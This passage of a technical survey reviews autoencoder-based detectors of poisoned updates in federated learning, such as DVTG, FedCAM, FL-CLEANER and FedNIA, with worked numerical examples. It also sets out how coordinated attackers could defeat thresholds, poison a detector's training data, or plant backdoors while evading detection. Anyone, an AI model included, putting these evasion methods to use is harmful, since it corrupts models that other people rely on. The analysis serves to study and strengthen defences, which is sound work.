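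The detection VAE also cuts off the usual Gaussian reference distribution at $-2.5$ and $2.5$, which should keep unusual updates out of remote regions of the compressed space. About 98.8% of a standard Gaussian lies within those limits, so the cutoff removes only extreme values. The encoder's distribution must also stay within the limits, because the Kullback–Leibler penalty is infinite if any of that distribution's probability falls outside them.

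### When the selection goes wrong

Huang assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The selection works only if the selection VAE also reconstructs honest updates better than poisoned ones, but Huang acknowledges that a VAE trained on a mixture of the two tends to learn to reconstruct both.

The six-client example, with one-component PCA in place of both VAEs, shows how a second round of training can make a bad selection worse. PCA fitted to all six updates gives errors of 0 for the attackers and 4, 1, 1 and 4 for the honest clients. The half with the lowest errors contains both attackers and one honest client, so two thirds of the presumed clean data is poisoned, although a third of the clients are malicious. These three updates lie on a straight line, so a second PCA fitted to them reconstructs all three perfectly. The threshold is then zero, and the server rejects the other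 three honest clients. The attack shifts the average by 2.67, compared with 2 when the server uses PCA and the mean filter, and 1.33 when it uses no filter.

The selection works with one attacker at distance 2 among five clients, because the attacker has the highest error and the two lowest errors belong to honest clients. DVTG can therefore improve on a contaminated detector that still gives attackers the highest errors, but not on one that has learned to reconstruct their updates.

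Selecting the lowest errors also excludes many honest clients. With 10% of clients malicious, the detection VAE's training data omits at least 40 of every 90 honest updates, the ones the selection VAE reconstructs worst. The threshold then comes from a group chosen for its low errors. If honest errors follow a normal distribution and nobody attacks, the lower half has a mean 0.80 standard deviations below the overall mean and a standard deviation 0.60 times the original. A threshold two of these smaller standard deviations above the lower half's mean is only 0.41 original standard deviations above the overall mean, and would reject 34% of honest clients. If 10% of clients were malicious and all had high errors, it would reject about 29% of honest clients.

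### What DVTG achieved

Huang tested DVTG on non-IID MNIST data, with 100 clients that mostly had images of two digits each. Huang compared it with a single VAE that the server trained on all the updates, which directly tests how contamination affects a federated detector.

| Attack | Malicious clients | F1, single VAE | F1, DVTG | Recall, single VAE | Recall, DVTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 10% | 0.824 | 0.920 | 0.804 | 0.899 |
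| Sign flipping | 30% | 0.804 | 0.912 | 0.782 | 0.906 |
| Additive noise | 10% | 0.764 | 0.976 | 0.826 | 0.953 |
| Additive noise | 30% | 0.827 | 0.986 | 0.800 | 0.966 |

The single VAE still caught about four out of five attackers despite the contamination. The choice of attacks probably helped. Noise attackers each add different random noise, which a VAE cannot compress into a common pattern. Sign-flipping attackers reverse updates from different local datasets, so their updates also differ from one another. Attackers that all send the same update would be a much harder test of the selection, but Huang did not try this.

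The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 200 times smaller than in the FREPD tests, but was still random in every parameter. With 30% sign-flipping attackers, the global model reached nearly 90% accuracy with DVTG and about 50% with no defence. Under additive noise, accuracy stayed above 88% with DVTG and reached about 80% with the single VAE. The comparison does not show whether the gain came from the selection, the truncated Gaussian or the different threshold.

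The detection figures are hard to reconcile. For additive noise with 30% malicious clients, Huang reports a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.966, which give an F1 of 0.981, not the reported 0.986. For sign flipping with 10% malicious clients, the reported precision implies about 0.5 false alarms among 90 honest clients, while the reported accuracy implies about 2. Both are far below the 29% false-alarm rate in the normal-distribution example. This could be because the server computed the threshold from the selection VAE's errors and applied it to smaller errors from the detection VAE. The thesis does not specify which VAE's errors the server used to compute the threshold.

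### Training in real time

*基于β-VAE 的联邦学习异常更新检测算法* (roughly, "A β-VAE-based algorithm for detecting abnormal updates in federated learning", 2024) trains its detector during the federated rounds. A β-VAE multiplies the Kullback–Leibler penalty by a factor $\beta$. Values above 1 make the network keep less information about each update, so it reconstructs the main patterns and loses unusual details.

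The server first stabilises the training data by suppressing random attributes of the samples. It then trains the β-VAE and compares each client's anomaly score with a threshold that changes over time. Training in real time should avoid FREPD's problem with outdated early rounds. But if the training samples are the clients' current updates, attackers could try to poison the detector each time it trains. Suppressing random variation could help against scattered noise, but coordinated attackers create a consistent pattern, which this step might make clearer and easier for the network to learn.

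The tests covered logistic regression on MNIST, a convolutional network on FEMNIST and a recurrent network that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The final models were more accurate than those trained with the other defences in the comparison, but accuracy alone does not show how clean the detector's training data was.

### Repairing suspicious updates

A detector can also use an autoencoder's output to correct suspicious updates instead of rejecting them. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this as the last of its four steps. This step targets attacks that add so little noise to an honest update that a filter would struggle to detect the change.

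Before the autoencoder runs, the server favours clients with a good record and rejects updates that point in nearly the same direction as another client's. It then applies a PCA filter like the one in Divide-and-Conquer, but first scales each update to length one, so an attacker cannot change the direction of the principal component by sending a very large update. The filter also splits the clients into two groups by their projection scores, but keeps both groups if their mean directions are similar enough, so it does not have to discard a group of honest clients in every round.

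The autoencoder learns from past updates that these filters accepted and takes only the weights between the last two layers as input. The server divides the current updates into two groups by reconstruction error and replaces only the high-error group with their reconstructions. An honest client with unusual data therefore keeps some influence on the model.

PCA illustrates what the repair removes. In the earlier two-parameter example, the mean is zero and the only component is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The update $(4,-3)$ is at right angles to the component, so its reconstruction is $(0,0)$ and the repair removes it entirely. The update $(4,3)$ becomes $(2.88,\,3.84)$, which is nearly as long. Repair therefore works against a harmful change that the autoencoder has not learned, but leaves most of one that lies along a learned direction.

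Wan and colleagues measured how much each step contributed on CIFAR-10, with moderately non-IID data and 15 malicious clients among 50. The "little is enough" attack adds carefully limited noise, while inner product manipulation reverses the direction of an honest update.

| Version of the defence | Little is enough | Inner product manipulation | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
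| All four steps | 73.4% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 73.4% |
| Without the autoencoder | 71.4% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Without the PCA filter | 72.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% | 68.0% |

Adding the autoencoder raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The gain was largest under label flipping, even though the autoencoder was meant to correct slightly altered updates. Part of the benefit may come from smoothing honest updates, which a test without attackers could check. The PCA filter mattered much more against label flipping, where removing it lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points.

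The autoencoder still has no independent clean reference. If the other filters repeatedly accept an attack, the autoencoder can learn to reconstruct it, and the repair will preserve the poison. The filter for similar directions helps prevent this by rejecting any two updates whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. Attackers could avoid rejection by each adding independent random noise at least half as long as the harmful part they share. Averaging would cancel most of the noise but leave the harmful part.

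Wan and colleagues state that accuracy falls when attackers outnumber honest clients, because the server has to assume that most clients are reliable. Below that point, the full defence lost little accuracy. Against the "little is enough" attack, accuracy fell from 74.8% with 10% malicious clients to 71.6% with 48%. These tests did not measure how many poisoned updates entered the autoencoder's training data.

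### Clients that add noise for privacy

Some clients add random noise to their updates to protect their data. Differential privacy sets a limit on how much the result may reveal about any one person. For two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's data, a randomised procedure $A$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D_1)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_2)\in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy and usually requires more noise. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.1. At $\varepsilon=5$ the factor is 148, and at $\varepsilon=30$ it is about ten trillion, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

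An autoencoder cannot compress independent noise, so the noise raises every client's reconstruction error. If each of $d$ entries has noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise adds an average of about $(d-k)s^2$ to the error of PCA with $k$ components. This increase varies between clients with a standard deviation of about $s^2\sqrt{2(d-k)}$. For 3,000 entries, a few components and $s=0.1$, the average increase is about 30 and the standard deviation about 0.8. A threshold set using noise-free updates could therefore reject every client. A threshold set using the current round's updates would adjust to the shared increase, but the differences between clients could still hide a small attack.

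Alonso and Alishahi, in *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), studied detection at different values of $\varepsilon$. Despite the title, they scored MNIST images rather than model updates. They altered some images slightly so that a classifier would misclassify them, and flagged an image if the autoencoder's loss was 0.03 above its baseline on unaltered data. When $\varepsilon$ was low, the loss was too erratic for this rule, so they discarded a whole batch of 200 images if the autoencoder's accuracy dropped by 0.2. Both rules need clean data to set the baseline.

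For $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1, the method caught 77.7% of the altered images on average and discarded 83.6% of the clean ones. Discarding 83.6% of all images at random would have caught more of the altered ones. With 3,000 altered images in the test set, the method discarded every image, clean and altered. For $\varepsilon$ from 5 to 30, it caught 95.7% of the altered images and discarded 41.0% of the clean ones. Even at $\varepsilon=30$, it discarded 26.9% to 36.0% of the clean images, depending on how many altered ones were present.

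Alonso and Alishahi recommend higher values of $\varepsilon$ for this method and accept that these weaken privacy. Their figures do not apply directly to client updates, which are structured differently from images. In a real deployment, the server would also have no access to the clients' images, so it could not run this test on them.

### Comparing the substitutes for clean data

FREPD and DVTG are most exposed to attackers who all send the same update from the first round, because their VAEs can learn it before detection starts. Rejecting near-identical updates first, as Wan and colleagues do, would make this attack harder. A distance filter avoids the training problem but cannot learn how honest clients normally differ. The right choice depends on what the server can reasonably assume about its clients, and most published experiments do not test those assumptions.

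| Method | What replaces the clean reference | What could break it | Did the experiments test that failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREPD, Gu and colleagues | Five early rounds without attacks | Attackers present from round one | No |
| FedCVAE, Gu and Yang | Geometric median and an untrained network, as Bellafqira and colleagues describe it | Poison close to the median, or honest clients far from it | Partly, with backdoors on IID MNIST |
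| DVTG, Huang | The half of the updates with the lowest errors | Coordinated poison that the selection VAE reconstructs well | No |
| β-VAE, *基于β-VAE 的联邦学习异常更新检测算法* | Stabilised training samples | Consistent poison in those samples | Unclear |
| Autoencoder repair, Wan and colleagues | Past updates that other filters accepted | Poison that those filters accept repeatedly | Not separately |
| Detection with privacy noise, Alonso and Alishahi | None; the baseline needs unaltered data | Strong privacy noise | Yes, on images only |

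## 2024 to 2026: reconstructing a model's behaviour or training instead of its weights

A random sample of parameters can miss the few that an attack changes most. Several detectors since 2024 are designed to avoid this problem by examining how a client's model behaves. The server runs each client's model on a set of probe inputs and records the activations, which are the output values of the network's units. An autoencoder then reconstructs these activations instead of the parameters. Another method aims to reconstruct the client's training by searching for data that could have produced the update.

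All of these methods need every client's model in readable form, so they are no more compatible with secure aggregation than the earlier detectors.

### How activations weight a change

Let $a(w,z)$ be the activations that a model with parameters $w$ produces for the input $z$. If a client changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, the activations change by approximately

$$a(w+\Delta,z)-a(w,z)\approx J(z)\,\Delta$$

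where $J(z)$ is the table of derivatives of each activation with respect to each parameter. The squared length of this change is

$$\Delta^{\top}J(z)^{\top}J(z)\,\Delta$$

The squared length of the update, $\Delta^\top\Delta$, counts every parameter equally. *FedNIA* uses a first-order approximation to argue that activations instead weight a parameter change by its effect on the model.

Changes of the same size to a model's weights can have very different effects on its output. In the digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues, for example, the output node for each class has 512 weights, which it multiplies by the signals $h$ from the previous layer. Among weight changes of a given length, one that points along $h$ has the largest effect on the node's score. A change of that length in a random direction typically has about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4%, of that effect. Label flipping shifts the weights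 along the average $h$ of the relabelled images, so it should affect the scores for similar images much more than random variation of the same size.

The weighting depends on the probe inputs, though, because $J(z)$ differs for every input. Suppose an attacker's training turns one hidden unit into a detector for four white pixels. The unit outputs zero unless the four pixel values, each between 0 and 1, add up to more than 3.5. If the probe inputs are uniform random noise, only about 0.26% of them will activate the unit. With 100 such inputs, there is a 77% chance that none will, in which case the server will find no trace of the unit in that round. Activations therefore help find a backdoor only if planting it also changes how the model responds to inputs without the trigger.

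### FedCAM's labelled images

FedCAM, the 2024 detector by Bellafqira and colleagues, uses 100 labelled images from the MNIST test set as probe inputs. Before federated training starts, the server trains a copy of the classifier on these images and saves the model after every pass. It runs each saved model on the images, records the 128 activations in the second-to-last layer, and subtracts their geometric median across the saved models. A CVAE then learns to reconstruct the differences, with the digit in each image as its label, because a pattern that is normal for a 3 may be abnormal for an 8.

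In each federated round, the server computes the same activations for every client's model and subtracts their geometric median across clients. The CVAE reconstructs the results, and the server averages each client's reconstruction errors over the 100 images. It rejects any client whose average is above the mean for that round.

This detector can be small. Its CVAE has 100 units in the encoder, an 8-number compressed vector and 100 units in the decoder, which makes about 30,000 weights if the label enters as ten extra inputs. The detector's size depends on the width of the chosen layer, so a classifier with many more parameters doesn't necessarily need a larger detector.

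The training examples, however, show how one model changes from pass to pass on a single dataset, while the server later uses the CVAE to check models from different clients within a round. Differences between passes may be similar enough to differences between clients when all clients have similar data. When clients have different data, the training set includes no examples of models from honest but unusual clients.

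Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM only on IID data. They divided the MNIST training images among 1,000 clients and selected 50 clients per round, with 10% or 30% of clients malicious. Under sign flipping and additive noise, FedCAM and FedCVAE both kept accuracy close to that of training without an attack. FedCAM also did so when attackers set all their parameters to zero, which Bellafqira and colleagues count as an advantage over FedCVAE. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, so an all-zero model may not stand out in a parameter sample, but its activations do because they are the same for every image.

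In the backdoor test, attackers added a 10×10-pixel white square to images of the digit 8 and labelled them as 3. FedCAM blocked the backdoor from the start and kept accuracy at about 90%. The probe images did not contain the square, so the CVAE must have picked up side effects of the backdoor training. These were likely here because each client had only about 60 images and the square covers 13% of an image. A better-trained backdoor with a smaller trigger might leave weaker side effects.

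### FL-CLEANER and non-IID clients

In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) adapted FedCAM to clients whose data differ from one another. The first version of their method was called FedCLEAN. They found that honest clients with the most unusual data often had errors as high as the attackers'. They also wanted to replace the mean-error threshold, which rejects about half of the clients in a round without attackers.

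The server again trains a copy of the model on a very small labelled dataset, this time with 250 images, or 500 for backdoor attacks. The copy starts from the same initial parameters as the federated model, so its hidden units should correspond more closely to those in the clients' models. The server discards the activations from the first ten passes, which vary widely, and saves those from the next ten. With 250 images, this gives 2,500 training examples, each with activations from every layer of the model instead of a single layer.

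As in FedCAM, the server subtracts the geometric median from the activations. The activations drift as training continues, but Ben Ghali and colleagues report that the distribution of their deviations from the median stays stable. The server then applies the sigmoid function, which maps every deviation to a value between 0 and 1 and zero deviation to 0.5. If the CVAE's outputs are also between 0 and 1, no client's mean squared error can exceed 1, however extreme its parameters.

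The deviations are so small that the CVAE could fail to learn anything useful. When all the reconstruction errors are tiny, training may reduce only the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The encoder's output then stops depending on its input (posterior collapse), and the decoder can produce only a typical output for each label. The reconstruction error would measure only the distance from that output. To prevent this, the server sets the penalty's weight to zero for the first ten of the CVAE's 20 training passes and then raises it.

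FL-CLEANER still needs a small probe set of clean data, which Ben Ghali and colleagues suggest a server could get from open sources or trusted clients. In their experiments, though, the probe images came from the test sets of the same datasets that supplied the clients' data. They did not report how results change with the size or content of the probe set. A server with a few hundred images from a different source might get worse results.

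### Trust propagation

FL-CLEANER replaces the mean threshold with a search for a gap between honest and malicious clients. The server sorts the clients by reconstruction error and accepts the one with the lowest error. It then accepts the next client if its error is at most $\delta$ higher than that of the last accepted client, and continues until it reaches a larger gap. It rejects every client beyond the gap. The permitted step is a fixed share of the range of errors in the round:

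$$\delta=\lambda\,(\max_i e_i-\min_i e_i),\qquad \lambda=0.3$$

Suppose 50 honest clients have evenly spaced errors from 0.01 to 0.05. The permitted step is 0.012, and neighbouring errors differ by less than 0.001, so the server accepts everyone. A threshold at the mean would reject 25 of them. If attackers with errors of 0.4 replace 15 of these clients, the permitted step rises to about 0.12. The gap between 0.05 and 0.4 is much larger, so the server rejects all the attackers and keeps all the honest clients.

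Because the permitted step grows with the range of errors, one attacker with a large error can cause the server to accept others. If the honest clients have errors of 0.01 and two attackers have errors of 0.10, the step is 0.027 and the server rejects both attackers. If a third attacker joins with an error of 0.50, the step rises to 0.147 and the server accepts the first two. The sigmoid limits the third attacker's error but does not prevent this masking.

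Attackers can also avoid rejection by spreading out their errors so that no gap exceeds the permitted step. Suppose ten honest clients have errors of 0.1 and four attackers have errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The permitted step is 0.24 and every gap is 0.2, so the server accepts all four attackers, whereas a mean threshold would have rejected them. The reported experiments use one attack at a time with fixed settings, so the attackers' errors are more likely to form a compact group.

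### FL-CLEANER's results

Ben Ghali and colleagues used 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and selected half the clients in each round. They tested two non-IID splits of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The first randomly divided each class unevenly among the clients. The second gave every client only two classes, and the number of images per client fell from about 690 to about 40.

The tests of FL-CLEANER covered four untargeted attacks: sign flipping, additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, setting every parameter to 0.01, and multiplying the client's update by ten. FL-CLEANER caught every attacker and rejected no honest clients during an attack. When there was no attack, it wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of honest clients, which is less than one client every two rounds with 50 clients per round.

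These attacks changed the parameters less than those in the FREPD experiments did, but some still had drastic effects on the model. If all the weights are 0.01, every unit in a fully connected layer produces the same output. The output nodes therefore all give the same value, and the classifier can't favour any class. A detector that examines activations should easily detect such a model, so the perfect results don't show how well it would detect one that works almost normally.

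The comparison with FedCVAE also adds some doubt about how FedCVAE works. Like Bellafqira and colleagues, Ben Ghali and colleagues describe its network as untrained, but they also say they trained it on 10,000 test images to follow FedCVAE's original settings.

The backdoor tests are closer to the case of a model that works normally on most inputs. They used the first data split and a white square as the trigger. In the distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on only part of the square, and the model learns the whole pattern when the server combines their updates. In Neurotoxin, attackers avoid the parameters with the largest gradients, because honest clients are more likely to overwrite changes there. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after 50 rounds and then the model's accuracy on clean images. FLAME is another filter against backdoors.

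| Dataset and attack | No defence | FLAME | FLDetector | FL-CLEANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, distributed | 95.4% / 21.2% | 0.0% / 9.8% | 11.9% / 85.7% | 0.2% / 95.0% |
| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 9.1% / 92.8% | 0.0% / 16.8% | 9.6% / 93.9% | 0.0% / 95.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, distributed | 6.1% / 65.8% | 9.1% / 42.1% | 16.3% / 75.0% | 0.2% / 67.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 100% / 59.6% | 23.4% / 54.1% | 43.9% / 71.4% | 0.3% / 69.1% |

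Attack success rates under FL-CLEANER are very low throughout, but two of the four attacks barely worked even without a defence. In the distributed attack on MNIST, the undefended model classified only 21.2% of clean images correctly. A model that gave the attacker's target class for almost every image would produce similar figures, so this looks more like a broken model than a hidden backdoor. Only the Neurotoxin attack on Fashion-MNIST planted a successful backdoor while leaving the model reasonably accurate. FL-CLEANER reduced that backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.3%, its strongest result against a targeted attack.

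Ben Ghali and colleagues call FL-CLEANER the only effective defence in the comparison that does not reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector produced more accurate models under both attacks, but it was much less effective at stopping Neurotoxin.

### FedNIA: noise in place of images

*FedNIA* (2025, revised in 2026) needs no images. In each round, the server generates 100 random noise inputs, feeds them to the global model and every client's model, and averages each model's activations over the inputs. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the global model's activations, then applies it to the clients' activations. The server trains the autoencoder for 50 more passes in every round to keep up with changes in the global model.

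Layers have very different sizes, so the autoencoder has a separate branch for each one and its loss averages the errors of the $L$ layers:

$$\text{loss}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\alpha_l-\hat\alpha_l\rVert^2}{|\alpha_l|}}$$

Here $\alpha_l$ is the vector of activations in layer $l$, $\hat\alpha_l$ is its reconstruction and $|\alpha_l|$ is the number of activations. The classifier in the experiments has hidden layers with 256, 256 and 128 units. With ten classes, as in Fashion-MNIST, the output layer provides 1.5% of the activations but a quarter of the loss. This matters because label flipping has its clearest effect in the output layer. But the 2025 version scores clients by the ordinary distance between all their activations and the reconstructions, so larger layers can still dominate the score.

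Noise inputs can reveal label flipping even though they look nothing like the relabelled images. The hidden units in this classifier never output negative values. If an attacker moves the weights of the source class's output node by $-\eta h$, the node's score on a noise input with hidden signals $h'$ changes by $-\eta\,h\cdot h'$. This change is never positive, so averaging over noise inputs does not cancel it. Averaging can hide changes that raise an activation on some inputs and lower it on others.

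The server needs no data because it uses the global model in place of a clean reference, but detection then depends on earlier rounds. If the server accepts a backdoored update, the next global model contains part of the backdoor, and the autoencoder learns to treat that model's activations as normal. Later updates from the same attackers would then look less unusual. The early rounds are especially vulnerable because the autoencoder has had little training.

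### What the two-standard-deviation threshold can reject

FedNIA rejects clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the mean for the round. The justification is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Pr[X\ge\mu+k\sigma]\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

At $k=2$, the bound limits rejections to 20% of the honest clients in a round without attackers, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If the errors were normally distributed, the server would reject about 2%. A threshold at the mean error would reject far more.

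The same inequality limits how many attackers the server can reject. It applies to the errors of all the clients in a round, malicious ones included. Suppose that all honest clients have the same error and a share $f$ of clients are attackers with the same higher error. The attackers then lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however large their error is. With 2% of clients malicious, this is 7. With 10% it is 3, and with 20% it is exactly 2. Any variation among the honest clients pulls the attackers closer to the mean in these units, and at 20% they pass.

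For example, suppose nine of 50 clients are attackers with errors of 5, while the honest clients' errors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The threshold is 4.8, and the server rejects all nine attackers. With a tenth attacker, the threshold rises to 5.02 and the server accepts all ten. It would still accept them if their errors were 100 instead of 5, because the threshold would rise with them.

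*FedNIA* assumes that malicious clients are a minority, because a majority could control the training. But its threshold lets the server reject every attacker in the same round only if they make up less than 20% of clients. The experiments go up to 20%, where rejecting them all is impossible.

The 2026 version also tested thresholds of one and three standard deviations. The lower threshold produced many more false alarms, and the higher one missed many more attackers. Cantelli's bound probably explains part of the increase in missed attackers, since at three standard deviations the server always rejects fewer than 10% of the clients in a realistic round.

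### FedNIA's results

The experiments used 50 clients, of which one to ten were malicious. The datasets were EMNIST (handwritten characters) and Fashion-MNIST, and the 2026 version added CIFAR-10. In the targeted label-flipping test, attackers relabelled class 1 as 7 and class 2 as 5. Other attackers flipped labels at random, distorted their training samples, or added a pixel backdoor to samples of class 1.

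| Attack | What happened as the malicious share rose from 2% to 20% |
|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping | FedNIA's accuracy on the targeted classes changed only slightly; the other methods did worse, especially on Fashion-MNIST |
| Backdoor | FedNIA kept the backdoor's success well below the other methods'; a single attacker had almost no effect even without a defence |
| Random label flipping | FedNIA kept relatively high accuracy, while the other methods lost much of theirs |
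| Sample poisoning | FedNIA's accuracy was fairly stable, with a smaller lead over the other methods |

*FedNIA* compares the methods' rankings across experiments with a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank higher than others. FedNIA ranked first in every setting, but in the 2026 version its lead was not statistically significant over an aggregation method based on the geometric median under backdoor attacks, or over FLAME under label flipping. If backdoors are the main concern, the geometric median might therefore work about as well, and it doesn't require training an autoencoder.

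Good results with 20% of clients malicious are surprising because the threshold can reject only a limited number of clients. If the attackers' errors differ, the server can still remove the most conspicuous attackers, and the model may tolerate the rest. The accuracy figures don't show how many attackers the server accepted.

FedNIA seems to do little harm in rounds without attackers. With 100 honest clients, its accuracy rose more slowly than plain averaging's at first, while the autoencoder was learning, but reached about the same level.

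In the 2025 version, every client received an equal number of images drawn at random from the whole dataset. The paper describes this data as non-IID, but the split is IID by the definition of McMahan and colleagues, and honest clients differ only by chance. The 2026 version leaves extreme data imbalance and more advanced adaptive attackers for future research.

### Heat maps from a single image

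A server may need far less information than a model's activations for many inputs contain. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) represents each client's model with a heat map of one image, showing which parts of the image contribute most to the model's score for a chosen class.

They compute it with LayerCAM, an existing method for explaining image classifiers. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the activation at position $(i,j)$ in channel $k$ of the last convolutional layer, and let $Y^{(c)}$ be the score for class $c$. The heat map is

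$$M^{(c)}(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^{(c)}}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\right)A_k(i,j)\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A position is bright if its activations are strong and increasing them would raise the score.

In each round, the server picks a test image and trains an autoencoder on all the clients' heat maps, including the attackers'. It marks a client as suspicious if the client's reconstruction error exceeds the mean by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Every three rounds, it removes the clients it marked in at least two of them, so that a single bad result doesn't remove an honest client.

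Zheng and colleagues tested their method, LayerCAM-AE, with 21 honest clients and three attackers who could observe the honest clients' models. The attackers aimed to lower the global model's accuracy while keeping their own models within a set distance of the global model. The tests used two datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100, each with two image networks and with both IID and non-IID data. Zheng and colleagues report that LayerCAM-AE found every attacker and raised no false alarms in all eight combinations.

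Multi-Krum, which filters clients by the distances between their parameters, found at most 10% of the attackers. This large difference supports the argument that a small parameter change can visibly affect behaviour. The heat maps were less reliable without the autoencoder. When Zheng and colleagues replaced it with the distance-based Krum rule, they found between 34% and 99.7% of the attackers.

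The autoencoder's success is harder to explain, since the server trained it on the attackers' maps too. In one CIFAR-100 test, the average reconstruction error was 0.214 for each of the three attackers and 0.006 or 0.007 for every honest client. The autoencoder has 128 hidden units and only 24 maps to learn in each round, so even a linear autoencoder of that size could reproduce them all perfectly. The method probably works because training stops after 200 passes, before the network has learned the attackers' maps. As the worked example showed, early stopping can fail when attackers are numerous and alike.

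Zheng and colleagues ran a test with 12 attackers among the 24 clients. The final model's accuracy stayed within about eight percentage points of its level with three attackers, but they do not give detection rates for this test. If the attackers' errors were all equal, those errors could be at most one standard deviation above the mean, so the server would need a threshold below that to catch the attackers.

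These tests did not include backdoors or label flipping. One image is a narrow basis for detecting either, because the heat map of a bus may look normal even if attackers have changed how the model classifies dogs. The results also depend on the explanation method. With Grad-CAM, an older method, some honest clients produced blank maps, which the autoencoder flagged as suspicious.

### Could training have produced this update?

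In *FedREDefense*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) use the term "reconstruction error" quite differently, to test each update separately for whether real training could have produced it. Their central finding is that a small amount of "distilled local knowledge" can approximately reproduce an update from genuine training, but not one an attacker crafted by hand.

Distillation here means finding a small synthetic dataset that has nearly the same effect on a model as a client's real data. In outline, the server starts from the global model $w_t$ and looks for the synthetic data $D$ that comes closest to reproducing the update:

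$$e_i=\min_D\,\lVert\Delta_i-\mathrm{Train}(w_t,D)\rVert^2$$

$\mathrm{Train}(w_t,D)$ is the update from training on $D$. This kind of search trains the model on synthetic examples, compares the resulting update with the client's, adjusts the examples to reduce the difference, and repeats. The server then rejects clients whose updates still have a large error.

The output layer shows why some updates could not have come from any training data. By the gradient formula given earlier, each step changes the weights of the node for class $c$ by $\eta(y_c-p_c)h$. The labels $y_c$ and the probabilities $p_c$ each add up to one across the classes, so these changes add up to zero. This holds for any image and label, and for any number of steps of plain gradient descent.

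Suppose a model has three classes, one weight per node and $\eta h=1$. If it gives the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the three weights change by $0.3$, $-0.2$ and $-0.1$, which add up to zero. An attacker who adds noise of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 sends $0.8$, $-0.1$ and $0.1$, which add up to 0.8. The closest changes that add up to zero differ from these by $0.8/3$ in each weight, so no synthetic dataset could reduce the squared error below 0.21. A deep network has many more constraints of this kind, most of them far more complex. A sign-flipped update would still add up to zero, so its error would have to come from other constraints.

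This approach avoids several problems of the other detectors. Attackers have no detector to poison in advance, because the server fits the synthetic data to one update at a time. An honest client with unusual data should also pass, since its update still comes from training. The method doesn't need an honest majority, because the server doesn't compare clients with one another. Xie and colleagues report that it filtered out model poisoning attacks on three benchmark datasets, even with highly non-IID data and large numbers of malicious clients.

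The search requires the server to run a separate optimisation for each client, and the synthetic data may reveal something about the client's real data.

### Clients that train normally on wrong labels

A label-flipping client changes its labels but otherwise follows the training procedure. If it relabels the image in the three-class example as the second class, the weights change by $-0.7$, $0.8$ and $-0.1$, which also add up to zero. The server can reproduce this update with a synthetic image of the first class labelled as the second. The search does not require the synthetic labels to be correct, so the reconstruction error should be about as low as for an honest client.

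*FedREDefense* should therefore accept most label-flipping clients. It should also accept most backdoor attackers who train on images with a trigger and send the resulting update without scaling it up. This is consistent with the claims of Xie and colleagues, who distinguish genuine training from handcrafted model poisoning and report results for the latter. A server that also expects label flipping would need another filter, such as LFighter's comparison of the source and target nodes.

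## 2019 to 2026: whether an attacker's update can pass as honest

Reconstruction error measures how far an update is from the region the detector has learned, but not where the update falls within that region. An attacker can therefore do harm without raising the error if the update stays inside the region. Whether attackers can do this in practice depends on what they know about the honest clients and the detector, and few experiments have tested it directly.

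### Harm inside the learned region

In the worked example, PCA fitted to the four honest clients keeps only the first axis. If an attacker joins them and sends $(5,0,0)$, PCA reconstructs the update perfectly. Its error is zero, the same as for the honest updates, so the server accepts it and the average moves from 0 to 1 along the first axis. An update of $(50,0,0)$ would also have zero error and would move the average to 10.

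The components are the directions in which honest clients' updates differ most, and with non-IID data some of these directions probably affect accuracy. For example, clients without dog pictures lower the dog node's output, while clients with many raise it. If this difference is large enough to become a component, an update that moves far along it could damage dog recognition without increasing reconstruction error.

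A nonlinear autoencoder may reconstruct such extreme updates badly because its training data contains nothing like them. But its training doesn't guarantee a high error on them either.

The longest honest update has a length of 2, so the server could stop $(5,0,0)$ by rejecting anything longer. This length limit works well with the reconstruction error because each catches updates that the other accepts. For example, an attacker's update of $(0,2,0)$ would pass the length limit but have an error of 4.

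The server could also limit the compressed code. If the decoder accepts only codes between $-2$ and 2, the closest it can get to $(5,0,0)$ is $(2,0,0)$, and the error rises from 0 to 9. The mean error of the five clients is then 1.8, so a mean threshold rejects only the attacker. Huang's truncated Gaussian might have a similar effect, but Huang did not test it against this kind of attack.

Limits on the code can be tighter than a limit on length. Suppose honest clients vary by up to 10 along one component and up to 1 along another. A length limit that accepts all of them must allow at least 10 along both. Separate limits on the code for each component can allow 10 along the first and only 1 along the second.

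Neither limit fully solves the problem, because any limit that accepts the honest client at 2 also accepts an attacker at 2, who would shift the average of the five updates by 0.4. When honest clients differ more from each other, the limits have to be looser, so attackers can shift the average further.

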